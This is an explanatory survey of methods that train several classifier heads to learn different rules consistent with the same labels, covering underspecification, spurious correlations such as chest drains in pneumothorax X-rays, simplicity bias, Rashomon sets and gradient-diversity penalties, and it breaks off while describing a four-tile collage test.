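# Training several classifier heads that each explain the same labels differently

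## Why one dataset can support several rules

Methods that train several classifier heads to explain the same labels differently are designed for data that fit more than one rule. Chest X-rays are a well-documented example. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a thin tube that is visible on the X-ray. A classifier trained on X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax" can therefore learn to recognise the collapsed lung, the tube, or some blend of the two.

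Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) measured how much this matters in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They took a network already trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and then marked every pneumothorax in the test set as "drain" or "no drain". The network's AUC (the probability that it ranks a random diseased film above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing) was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The patients without a drain most need the diagnosis, since a drain means that treatment has already begun.

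Later tests found the same tendency, though its size varies. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, did poorly on pneumothorax without a tube and notably better with one. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) attributes much of a performance gap between male and female patients to drains, because the gap was no longer statistically significant once the data had a balanced share of them. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model trained on both images and medical reports and found a gap of only 0.840 to 0.812. That gap is hard to interpret because three of the five films they inspected by eye showed a drain but were labeled "no drain".

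### Classifiers, backbones and heads

A neural network that classifies images has two parts. The backbone, which is nearly all of the network, turns an input x into a list of numbers g(x), called features. The head is a small output layer that turns those features into a probability for each class, so the whole classifier is f(x) = h(g(x)). A backbone can have more than one head. Two heads h₁ and h₂ on the same features give two classifiers, and the second head adds very little to the network's size. In one test, *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used a small network in which each extra head added 34 adjustable numbers, while a separate network would have added 3,394.

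Training adjusts those numbers to reduce a loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 on the right answer costs about 0.01, and a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69. Standard training, which has the formal name empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss over the n labelled examples:

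f_ERM = the f that minimises (1/n) Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

All n training examples come from one distribution, called the source, such as chest X-rays from one group of hospitals over some years. The ERM formula has no term for how the classifier reaches its answers. If a rule based on the drain and a rule based on the lung both bring the average loss to almost zero, ERM gives no reason to prefer either. The difference between the rules appears only on target data, which are the inputs from wherever the classifier is later used.

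### Four quadrants, three boundaries

Lee and colleagues built a toy problem that isolates this situation. Each input is a point in a square, with a horizontal coordinate a and a vertical coordinate b, both between −1 and 1. The labelled points lie in two opposite quadrants, with class 0 in the upper left and class 1 in the lower right. The other two quadrants contain no labelled points.

A vertical line through the centre separates the classes perfectly. So does a horizontal line, and so does the rising diagonal.

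| Rule | Upper left (labelled 0) | Lower right (labelled 1) | Upper right (no labels) | Lower left (no labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical boundary: class 1 if a > 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Horizontal boundary: class 1 if b < 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagonal boundary: class 1 if a > b | 0 | 1 | 1 below the line, 0 above | 1 below the line, 0 above |

Every upward-sloping line through the centre fits the labelled points, so infinitely many rules are possible. The vertical and horizontal rules assign opposite labels to every point in the two unlabelled quadrants, and the diagonal rule matches each of them on half of those points. Lee and colleagues generated target data with points in all four quadrants and made the vertical rule correct. They could as easily have chosen the horizontal rule without changing the labelled points.

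### Why held-out data cannot settle the matter

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this condition its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many different predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the source. The labelled data then do not determine which predictor is intended.

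Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, a random part of the labelled examples that they set aside before training. This test detects a network that has only memorised its training examples, but it can't detect the wrong choice of rule, because a random part of the source has the same gaps as the rest. In the quadrant problem, the held-out points also lie in the upper left and the lower right, so all three rules score 100%, and adding more such points wouldn't distinguish them.

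D'Amour and colleagues demonstrated this effect in full-sized networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photograph collection, changing only the random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and other random parts of training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on held-out photographs, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Average accuracy fell to 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Held-out accuracy did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated versions.

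Underspecification differs from a second, similar-looking kind of failure. Dermatologists sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions that they judge to be cancerous. The marks may carry information that the photograph of the lesion lacks. If so, a classifier that uses them beats any classifier that does not, as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data. The intended rule, which ignores the marks, is then not among the best on the source data. In an underspecified problem, the intended rule is among the best, but nothing in training favors it over the others. Methods that train several accurate heads suit underspecified problems because they search among rules that already fit the labels.

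### Simplicity bias

The rules all have the same loss, but gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that lowers the loss, tends to learn some of them rather than others. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) studies its bias toward easy features. The paper measures how easy a feature is by the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows.

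One dataset that Shah and colleagues used has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to predict the label perfectly. In the first coordinate, a single cut separates the two classes. In each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. After training, the researchers shuffled one set of coordinates across the examples, which destroys its connection to the label. Shuffling the first coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded coordinates together had no effect. The result was the same with one easy coordinate and 249 banded ones.

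When Shah and colleagues removed the easy coordinate, the same networks used the bands to reach 100% accuracy with the same number of examples. More surprisingly, the networks still preferred the easy coordinate when it was less accurate than the bands. In this test, noise capped the easy coordinate's accuracy at 95%, while the banded coordinates, now with seven bands, still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the noisy coordinate and scored about 95% on test data.

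These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the extreme form of the bias holds more widely. They did prove it for a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of their data. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that the earlier experiments used semi-synthetic data because features are easier to define there, and they define and analyze the bias more rigorously for networks with one hidden layer. In photographs, nobody can count how many straight pieces a decision boundary based on "background" or "beak" would need. We can apply the weaker claim to photographs with some confidence, which is that networks tend to rely on whichever predictive feature is easier to extract.

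### Why new random seeds do not help

An obvious way to look for different rules is to train the network several times with different seeds. Lee and colleagues tested this on a version of the quadrant problem with three coordinates. For every trained model, they computed the correlation between each coordinate and the model's output, then rescaled the three values to sum to one. This let them represent each model as a point in a triangle, with models that use only one coordinate at the corners and models that use all three about equally in the middle.

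The independently trained models used a roughly equal mix of the three coordinates. When Lee and colleagues trained sets of two, three and five heads to differ, the heads came much closer to the corners. The independent models probably mixed the coordinates because gradient descent drifts, from almost any start, toward the boundary that stays farthest from the labelled points. When all the coordinates are equally easy, that boundary combines them. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same drift in two dimensions, with ordinary training settling near the diagonal that cuts through the quadrants where the rules conflict.

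Training runs also agree when one feature is easier to learn than the others, because they all rely on that shortcut. Shah and colleagues averaged networks trained independently on their banded data, and the combined predictor still ignored every banded coordinate.

The ImageNet experiment shows that seeds do change behaviour, and D'Amour and colleagues found the same with BERT, a language model. They trained 100 versions to score how similar two sentences are, and all did about equally well at this task. However, the correlation between the versions' gender associations for professions and US employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. A new seed can therefore shift how heavily a model depends on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues treat such shifts as a sign that the data do not determine a single predictor, but they state that retraining does not explore the candidate predictors exhaustively.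 A developer who wants one head based on the lung and another based on the drain would be relying on chance if they only retrained with new seeds.

### Complete and incomplete correlation

A spurious correlation is a link between the label and an unintended feature that holds in the source data but may fail elsewhere. Daniels and colleagues distinguish incomplete correlations, which some labelled examples break, from complete ones, in which the unintended feature predicts every source label.

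In the X-rays, drains and pneumothorax are only partly correlated. In the test set of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain. The network must also have used the lung to some extent, or its AUC on the 20% without a drain would have been near 0.5. In the test set of Pedersen and colleagues, 63% of the films labelled diseased and 46% of those labelled healthy show a drain, so a rule based on the drain alone would do badly.

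Most research on spurious correlation deals with incomplete correlations, which some training examples break, and its main tool is to give these counterexamples more weight in the loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) shows that ordinary training by empirical risk minimization (ERM) can fail despite the counterexamples. On three datasets with incomplete correlations, ERM-trained networks correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples even in the groups that break the correlation, but misclassified many new examples from those groups. The networks had apparently memorized the rare cases individually and used the shortcut for everything else.

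When an unintended feature correlates completely with the label, there are no counterexamples to give more weight. *Agree to Disagree* (Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier methods generally assume the unintended feature is not fully predictive, and fail when it is. The quadrant problem has a complete correlation, and most methods for training diverse heads are designed first for this harder case.

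### The test sets, and worst-group accuracy

A handful of test sets recur throughout the research.

| Test set | Label | Unintended feature | Labelled training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-CIFAR | Automobile or truck | Digit 0 or 1 | 50,000 | No counterexamples |
| Waterbirds | Landbird or waterbird | Land or water background | 4,795 | 56 |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 |
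| MultiNLI | Entailed, neutral or contradictory | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or normal tissue | Not known; the hospital changes | 455,954 | Not defined |

Shah and colleagues made MNIST-CIFAR by stacking two small pictures, always pairing a handwritten zero with an automobile and a handwritten one with a truck. The four large networks they trained on it all used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. Lee and colleagues paired digits and vehicles at random in their target data. Pagliardini and colleagues introduced a similar dataset with pictures of clothing in place of the vehicles.

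For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the training images as 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and its smallest group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the classifier has to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" appear unusually often in the contradictions because of how people wrote the sentences.

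Lee and colleagues made completely correlated versions of these three datasets, marked with the suffix "-CC", by deleting from the source data the groups that break the correlation. This removes only 240 images from Waterbirds, but it can remove far more from CelebA. The version that Daniels and colleagues use keeps only blond women and dark-haired men, which leaves out the 71,629 dark-haired women, the largest group in the original. The name "CelebA-CC" also covers different tasks, so results under that name are not always comparable. Lee and colleagues made four versions that replace hair colour and gender with other pairs of attributes, such as an open mouth and lipstick. Daniels and colleagues also changed MultiNLI-CC by merging "entailed" and "neutral" into one class.

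Average accuracy is a poor score for such data. A rule that used only the background would classify 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images correctly, or 95%, but would get every waterbird on land wrong. Researchers therefore divide the test examples into groups, one for each combination of label and unintended feature, and report the lowest accuracy in any group. This worst-group accuracy is zero for the background rule. Sagawa and colleagues found that ERM with standard settings reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The two figures were 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% and 65.7% on MultiNLI.

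Camelyon17 tests a difference between hospitals that nobody constructed. Its images are small patches of lymph-node tissue, and the target data are 600,030 unlabeled patches from a hospital that contributed nothing to the source data. There is no list of the features that stop predicting the label at the new hospital, so there are no groups to compare, and the score is plain accuracy at that hospital.

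## What makes an explanation valid, and two explanations different

To decide whether a head explains the labels at all, Lee and colleagues look at its loss on the source distribution. Let F be a class of models, such as all straight-line boundaries or all settings of one network's weights, and let L(f) be the average loss of model f on the source. The near-optimal set at level ε is

F_ε = { f in F : L(f) ≤ ε }

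where ε is a small threshold that the developer picks. Any rule in this set is a valid explanation. In the quadrant problem, if F contains the straight lines and L is the share of wrong answers, every upward-sloping line through the centre is valid even at ε = 0.

A valid explanation does not have to be the intended one. The background rule is exactly as valid as the bird rule on Waterbirds-CC. On the original Waterbirds, which includes some counterexamples, the background rule becomes valid only once ε reaches about 0.05.

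Near-optimal sets are also called Rashomon sets. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) traces the name to the statistician Leo Breiman, who took it in 2001 from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Most of this literature sets the threshold for membership relative to a reference model. Marx and colleagues include every model whose error rate is at most R(h₀) + ε, where R(h₀) is the error rate of the best model, h₀. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues) accepts any well-trained network as the reference, because finding the best one is hard.

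The choice of definition matters when the labels are noisy. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, no rule can get its error much below 0.2 on new data, so the absolute set at ε = 0.01 is empty while the relative one is not. With a complete spurious correlation and clean labels, the best loss is close to zero and the two definitions give nearly the same set.

### Why source predictions cannot separate valid rules

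If two rules each get at most 1% of source examples wrong, they disagree on at most 2% of those examples, because at least one rule is wrong wherever they disagree. Marx and colleagues prove more generally that a model in the relative set can disagree with the best model on at most 2R(h₀) + ε of the labelled examples. For this reason, Lee and colleagues argue that a learner should cover as much of the near-optimal set as possible.

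This argument holds only when the error is small. When it is large, equally good models can disagree often on labelled data. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points on which the best straight-line classifiers each make 25 mistakes and any two of them disagree on 50 points, the most the bound allows. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they found a classifier that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but contradicted its predictions for over 17% of people.

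### Grouping rules by their answers on target data

Lee and colleagues treat two valid rules f and g as equivalent if f(x) = g(x) for every x in an unlabelled target set D. This sorts the near-optimal set into classes, each containing all the valid rules that give the same answers on D.

For example, suppose the target set has two points, (0.8, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.8), both in the unlabelled upper-right quadrant. A shallow boundary through the centre passes below both points and gives them class 0. A steep boundary gives both class 1, and one with a slope in between gives the first point class 1 and the second class 0. The infinitely many possible straight lines therefore fall into three groups, according to the labels they give these two points.

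A network that can learn a curved boundary could also produce the fourth combination, class 0 for the first point and class 1 for the second. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, point out that a sufficiently flexible model class can fit the source data and still label the target points in every possible way. With q possible answers and n target points there are qⁿ labellings, so two answers and 100 points allow more than 10³⁰. Rules are easy to compare by their labels on the target set, but there are too many possible labellings to search.

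Equivalence also depends on which target examples the developer has. If every target photograph shows a bird in its usual surroundings, the bird rule and the background rule are equivalent.

### Recovering human concepts

Daniels and colleagues ask for more than valid heads with different answers. They start from K human concepts C₁, …, C_K, such as "waterbird" and "water background", each of which assigns 0 or 1 to every input. All the concepts agree perfectly on the source. On the target, every pair disagrees at least sometimes. The task, which they call diverse generalisation, is to train K heads so that each one recovers a different concept. In symbols, the heads f₁, …, f_K should minimise

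Σᵢ P_target( fᵢ(x) ≠ C_π(i)(x) )

where π(i) is the concept that belongs to head i. Nobody knows π during training, because nothing in the source labels says which head ought to be the bird head. Nor can training compute this sum, since the target examples have no labels. Researchers can compute it only on test sets where they know the value of every concept. Daniels and colleagues treat the problem as a step towards a further goal, which is to pick out the head for the one concept the developer wanted.

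How much the target data can reveal depends on how often the concepts conflict there. For two concepts, the mix rate is

r = P_target( C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x) )

and for more than two it is the share of target examples on which at least two of them disagree. A mix rate of 0 means that the complete correlation persists in the target data. At 1, the concepts give opposite answers on every target example. Benoit and colleagues use the "spurious ratio", the share of examples on which the two rules agree, which equals 1 − r. Lee and colleagues have a "mix ratio" that is a different quantity: it describes the source data, running from 0 for a complete correlation to 1 for the same mixture as the target. The mix rate has a large effect on which training loss works, and developers usually have to guess it.

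### Four senses of "different"

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, defines two models as exhibiting multiplicity if they perform alike on every chosen performance measure but differ by more than some threshold on another measure. The definition doesn't specify the other measure, and work on diverse heads uses at least four.

In the simplest sense, two explanations are different if their heads make different predictions on chosen examples, which is called output-space diversity. The equivalence classes and the mix rate both use this definition, and checking it requires only the heads' predictions.

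Heads can also differ in which changes to the input affect their predictions. This is called input-space diversity. In the quadrant problem, moving a point straight up or down never changes the vertical rule's prediction, but it can change the horizontal rule's. Such differences can appear even on source data, where the heads' predictions agree. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions most relevant to a prediction, to two heads trained on MNIST-CIFAR. Both heads predicted the same label for the same source image, one from the digit and the other from the vehicle.

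A large set of valid models doesn't guarantee much disagreement in their predictions, or much variety in the evidence they use. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on five datasets, varying one source of randomness at a time. Changing the initial weights often left fewer networks in the near-optimal set than changing the order of the training data, but those networks disagreed more in their predictions. On the tabular datasets, changing the initial weights also generally produced the least agreement about which inputs mattered, though the sources of randomness differed less on images.

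A difference in internal features is harder to interpret. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks of the form y = W₂W₁x, where W₁x is the list of internal features. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output the same for every input, because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the internal features can look completely different. In one demonstration, they chose weights that arranged the features of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved its task.

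Conversely, Braun and colleagues show that the same features can support different functions. This is normal for heads on a shared backbone, which receive the same g(x) and only weight it differently. One common test of similarity between separate networks, called stitching, feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another and checks whether the combination works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) cites networks that pass this test although they learned to use different visual cues, and argues that the measured similarity is misleading.

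In the last sense, two explanations differ when they use different human-meaningful concepts. In an example from Feng and colleagues, wing pattern and beak shape may identify a bird species equally well, and a birdwatcher would recognise them as two different ways to identify it. If the two features are also perfectly correlated in the target data, a classifier that uses wings and one that uses beaks never disagree there, but they still use different concepts. Feng and colleagues train networks that first predict a list of named concepts and then derive the label from that list, with a penalty when two networks' concept predictions are too similar. This requires a list of concepts in advance, from human annotators or an automatic procedure. Most methods for diverse heads have no such list and train for differences in predictions or sensitivity, which may not produce differences in concepts.

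### The inverted head

Two heads can disagree on every target photograph and still rely on the same features, as Lee and colleagues observe of heads that always give opposite answers. For example, if one head classifies birds by their background and the other returns the opposite of its answer, both rely on the background.

The partner has to fit the source labels to be valid, so it can reverse its answers only on the target. A straight line can't do this in the quadrant problem, because reversing the horizontal rule everywhere gets every labelled point wrong. Benoit and colleagues showed that one loss that rewards disagreement still leads to this reversed line when the target points cover all four quadrants evenly. Developers therefore have to check that heads are still valid after training. A more flexible network could reverse its answers only on the target, for instance by detecting a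 slight difference in image quality between source and target photographs.

The inverted background head classifies the bird correctly only when bird and background conflict, so its accuracy on the target equals the mix rate r. This is no better than guessing at r = 0.5 and perfect at r = 1, where the opposite of the background answer is always the bird answer. At r = 1, target predictions alone can't distinguish it from a genuine bird head, but a new photograph of a waterbird on water could.

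One remedy is to count a reversed labelling as the same labelling. Atanov, Filatov and colleagues (2022) do this in *Task Discovery*, a study of which labellings networks can learn and extend to new images. They define the similarity of two labellings as the share of examples on which they match or the share on which they are opposite, whichever is larger. An inverted pair scores 1, the maximum, and a pair that matches on half the examples scores 0.5, the minimum. But the true bird and background labellings also score 1 when the mix rate is 1, so this measure would rule out the right answer in that case. Lee and colleagues instead train heads to be statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's. This excludes the inverted partner, unless a head gives every example the same answer, but it still allows a less obvious failure.

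### The arbitrary split

Suppose that half the target photographs show landbirds and half show waterbirds, half have water backgrounds, and the mix rate is 0.5. Each combination of bird and background then makes up a quarter of the data. Heads A and B both answer correctly when the bird and background agree. For each photograph where the bird and background conflict, a coin toss decides which head gives the answer that matches the bird, and the other head gives the answer that matches the background.

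| Target photographs | Share | Bird rule | Background rule | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 25% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | 25% | 0 | 1 | 0 on half, 1 on half | Opposite of A |
| Waterbird on land | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 on half, 0 on half | Opposite of A |

Head A matches the bird rule on all of the agreeing half and on half of the conflicting half, so its accuracy on birds is 50% + ½ × 50% = 75%. Its accuracy on backgrounds is also 75%, by the same calculation, and head B scores 75% on both.

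Like the true pair, the heads disagree on every conflicting photograph, which is 50% of the data. They are also independent. The answers (0, 0) and (1, 1) each occur on 25% of photographs. The answer (0, 1) occurs on half of the landbirds on water and half of the waterbirds on land, or 12.5% + 12.5% = 25%, and (1, 0) occurs on the remaining 25%. Each head answers 1 half the time, so independence requires every combination to occur on ½ × ½ = 25% of photographs. The true pair has the same four frequencies, so no measure that uses only these frequencies can tell the two pairs apart.

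| Pair of heads, at r = 0.5 | Disagreement | Independent? | One head: bird / background accuracy | Other head: bird / background accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pair | 50% | Yes | 100% / 50% | 50% / 100% |
| Background head and its inverse | 100% | No | 50% / 100% | 50% / 0% |
| Arbitrary split | 50% | Yes | 75% / 75% | 75% / 75% |

A division by coin toss is unlikely to carry over to new photographs, because a head can only memorise it. Atanov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on randomly labelled images and found that the two networks in a pair agreed on new images about as often as chance. A systematic division is more worrying because it does extend to new images. For example, a head could follow the bird in bright photographs and the background in dark ones, while its partner does the reverse. If brightness is unrelated to the other two features and half the photographs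 are bright, the arithmetic is the same as for the coin toss. Daniels and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, noting that heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features as long as they still fit the source data.

Adding more heads doesn't guarantee that one of them will be accurate. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for n target points, there can be 2n − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most half the points and none is more than 50% accurate. For example, if four points have the correct labels 1111, the seven labellings 0000, 1100, 0011, 1010, 0101, 1001 and 0110 satisfy both conditions. This worst-case result shows that such sets exist, but not that training tends to find them.

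When two valid heads disagree on a target example, the source labels and the model class do not determine that example's label. With two classes, exactly one head is right. Their disagreement does not establish that they use different features, or that either has found a concept a person would recognise. Agreement is only weak evidence that the label is determined, since two heads can agree on an example that a third valid rule would label differently.

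### Do human concepts have natural boundaries?

Choosing the bird rule over the split requires a further preference. Daniels and colleagues take theirs, the low-density separation assumption, from semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples together. The assumption is that class boundaries pass through regions with few examples (*Minimum Density Hyperplanes*, 2015). *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) describes it as an instance of the cluster assumption, under which examples in the same cluster tend to share a class. Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts also run through sparse regions of the network's feature space. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, which is roughly that different learners, including people, settle on similar categories.

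The assumption doesn't help in the original quadrant problem, because the target points are spread evenly and the diagonal and vertical lines cross equally dense regions. Daniels and colleagues rebuilt the problem with four tight clouds of points (standard deviation 0.01), one in the middle of each quadrant. The vertical and horizontal boundaries now run through empty space, while the diagonal cuts two clouds in half. This version illustrates the assumption but doesn't test it, because the researchers put the gaps where they wanted the concepts to be.

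There are good reasons to doubt that real data satisfy this assumption. Blond hair shades into brown, and many photographs of faces presumably lie near any line between them. Density also depends on the features used to measure it, and Braun and colleagues found that a network can solve a task with features whose arrangement has little to do with that task. Even for ordinary classes, *Random Matrix Analysis to Balance between Supervised and Unsupervised Learning* (2023) notes that many questions about the assumption remain open.

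Atanov and colleagues searched for ways to label the CIFAR-10 photographs so that networks trained separately on the same labels would agree on new images. They found many besides the human labellings, including one that seemed to follow the image background. A labelling that networks learn consistently may therefore mean nothing to a person, or may be the shortcut that the developer wants to avoid.

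Requiring boundaries to pass through low-density regions may also fail to exclude a systematic split. Suppose that the photographs come from two cameras and form eight clusters, one for each combination of bird, background and camera. A head that follows the bird for one camera and the background for the other gives a single answer within each cluster, so its boundary can run entirely through the gaps between clusters. To reject that head, training would also have to favour simpler boundaries, or start from features in which the bird is easier to read than the camera. Benoit and colleagues likewise conclude from their proof that diversity must be combined with a learning algorithm that already favours rules that work on the target data.

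## Making heads differ with the labelled data alone

Valid heads give nearly the same answers on the source data, so methods that use no target data train for input-space diversity instead. They compare how small changes to the labelled examples affect each head's output.

### Perpendicular gradients

The usual measure of a reaction is the input gradient. Suppose a classifier gives each input x a score f(x) and predicts class 1 when the score is positive. The gradient ∇f(x) lists how fast the score changes as each coordinate of x increases. It points in the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest.

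Ross, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, call two models locally independent at x if the small step that raises one model's score fastest leaves the other model's score unchanged. For a model f₂, that step leads from x to x + ε∇f₂(x), where ε is a small number. Its effect on another model f₁ is approximately

f₁(x + ε∇f₂(x)) − f₁(x) ≈ ε ∇f₁(x) · ∇f₂(x)

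The dot product on the right is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. Ross and colleagues found it helpful to divide it by the lengths of the gradients, which leaves the cosine of the angle between them. Their training loss for a set of models is

Σₘ (average cross-entropy of fₘ) + λ Σ_{m≠l} (average of cos²(∇fₘ(x), ∇f_l(x)))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared cosine is 0 for perpendicular gradients and 1 for gradients that point the same way or in opposite ways, so a head and its inverse receive the full penalty. The penalty also has a statistical meaning. When tiny Gaussian noise disturbs x, the changes in the two scores have a correlation equal to the cosine, and their mutual information is −½ ln(1 − cos²). If the gradients are perpendicular, the change in one score gives no information about the change in the other.

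The quadrant problem shows how this affects the unlabelled regions. A linear score w₁a + w₂b has the same gradient, (w₁, w₂), at every point. The vertical rule has score a and gradient (1, 0), the horizontal rule has score −b and gradient (0, −1), and the diagonal rule has score a − b and gradient (1, −1).

| Pair of rules | Dot product | Cosine | Penalty (cos²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical and vertical | 1 | 1 | 1 |
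| Vertical and diagonal | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Vertical and horizontal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the labelled point (0.4, −0.4), in the lower right, the vertical and horizontal rules both give a score of 0.4 and predict class 1. Moving up to (0.4, 0.4), in the unlabelled upper right, leaves the vertical score at 0.4 but lowers the horizontal score to −0.4, so the two rules predict different classes. The diagonal score falls from 0.8 to 0, which means the new point is exactly on the diagonal rule's boundary.

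*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of this argument. Near a labelled point, a model's score is roughly its score at that point plus the gradient multiplied by the step away from it. The labels keep the score at the point nearly the same across valid models, so the models can differ only in their gradients. For a curved boundary, the approximation is reliable only over short steps, and the penalty has less direct control over what happens far from the data.

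In the quadrant problem, the penalty finds the right pair of rules. The valid gradients cover a quarter turn, from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and only the two at the ends are perpendicular. This result requires the labelled points to fill their quadrants. If they form two tight clouds in the middle of the quadrants, the valid gradients cover almost a half turn, which contains many perpendicular pairs. One such pair is (1, −0.2) and (−0.2, −1), where each rule mixes both coordinates. Perpendicular gradients therefore guarantee that two linear rules differ, but not that either rule matches a human concept.

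The number of coordinates also limits the number of models, since at most D gradients can be mutually perpendicular in D coordinates. The angles between gradients depend on the features' units, so Ross and colleagues recommend first rescaling the features to a common spread. Training took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary retraining because the penalty requires second derivatives.

### Different errors and different explanations

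Older methods for training ensembles, which are groups of models that usually make a joint prediction, mostly reward the models for making different errors on the training examples. Ross and colleagues compared their penalty with one of these methods, negative correlation learning, on two-dimensional datasets with gaps between the labelled points. The older method produced two identical boundaries when its diversity term was weak, and one model's accuracy fell to chance when the term was strong. A careful search for a strength in between produced two models that were each at least 90% accurate, but their boundaries had only shifted within the labelled region and kept the same shape outside it. The gradient penalty produced different boundaries over a wide range of λ.

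They then tested whether this helps on five standard real-world datasets, training on the half of the examples closest to the average and testing on the outer half. The combined models had an AUC of 0.96 on one dataset, against 0.87 for ordinary retraining, and 0.96 against 0.92 on another. On the other three, the gain was at most 0.01.

A study of intensive-care patients gives better evidence about explanations. Ross and colleagues predicted deaths in hospital from laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics, using records of 1,053,490 patient visits. With all the data, training with the penalty and ordinary retraining both reached an AUC of 0.750. With only 1,000 training examples, the penalty reached 0.711 and retraining reached 0.684. They also showed the models' gradients to two intensive-care clinicians. The ordinary models associated high creatinine with a somewhat lower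 risk of death, which confused the clinicians because high creatinine indicates kidney failure. In one of the models trained with the penalty, creatinine raised the predicted risk, as expected. Comparing the models showed that creatinine and blood urea nitrogen carry overlapping information about failing organs, and that the ordinary models had relied almost entirely on blood urea nitrogen for it. The explanations therefore differed in ways a specialist can recognise, although two clinicians' opinions are limited evidence.

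### Gradients at pretrained features

Teney and colleagues arrived at a very similar penalty from the problem of simplicity bias. In their experiments with photographs, a pretrained and frozen backbone turns each image xₖ into features zₖ, and many small heads classify those features. The loss is

Σᵢ (loss of head hᵢ) + λ Σ_{i≠j} Σₖ ∇hᵢ(zₖ) · ∇hⱼ(zₖ)

where each gradient is that of the head's highest class score. Unlike a squared cosine, this plain dot product can fall below zero, so training may favour opposite gradients over perpendicular ones. Training can also lower the penalty by making all the gradients small. Teney and colleagues tried cosines and several more elaborate measures, and none worked better.

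Training the models one after another did not work as well as training them together. On images that contained a digit, each new model in the sequence used another pixel of the same digit and never another part of the image. When all the models were trained at once, with a penalty on every pair, some of them used other parts.

### The collage test

To find out which features the models use, Teney and colleagues built collages of four tiles. One tile shows a handwritten 0 or 1 (MNIST), one a photographed house number 0 or 1 (SVHN), one a pullover or coat (Fashion-MNIST), and one an automobile or truck (CIFAR-10). In the 51,200 training collages, all four tiles predict the label perfectly, so this is a complete correlation with at least four valid rules. Each of the four test sets has 10,240 collages in which one tile still matches the label and the others are random, so a model can exceed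 50% accuracy only if it uses the matching tile.

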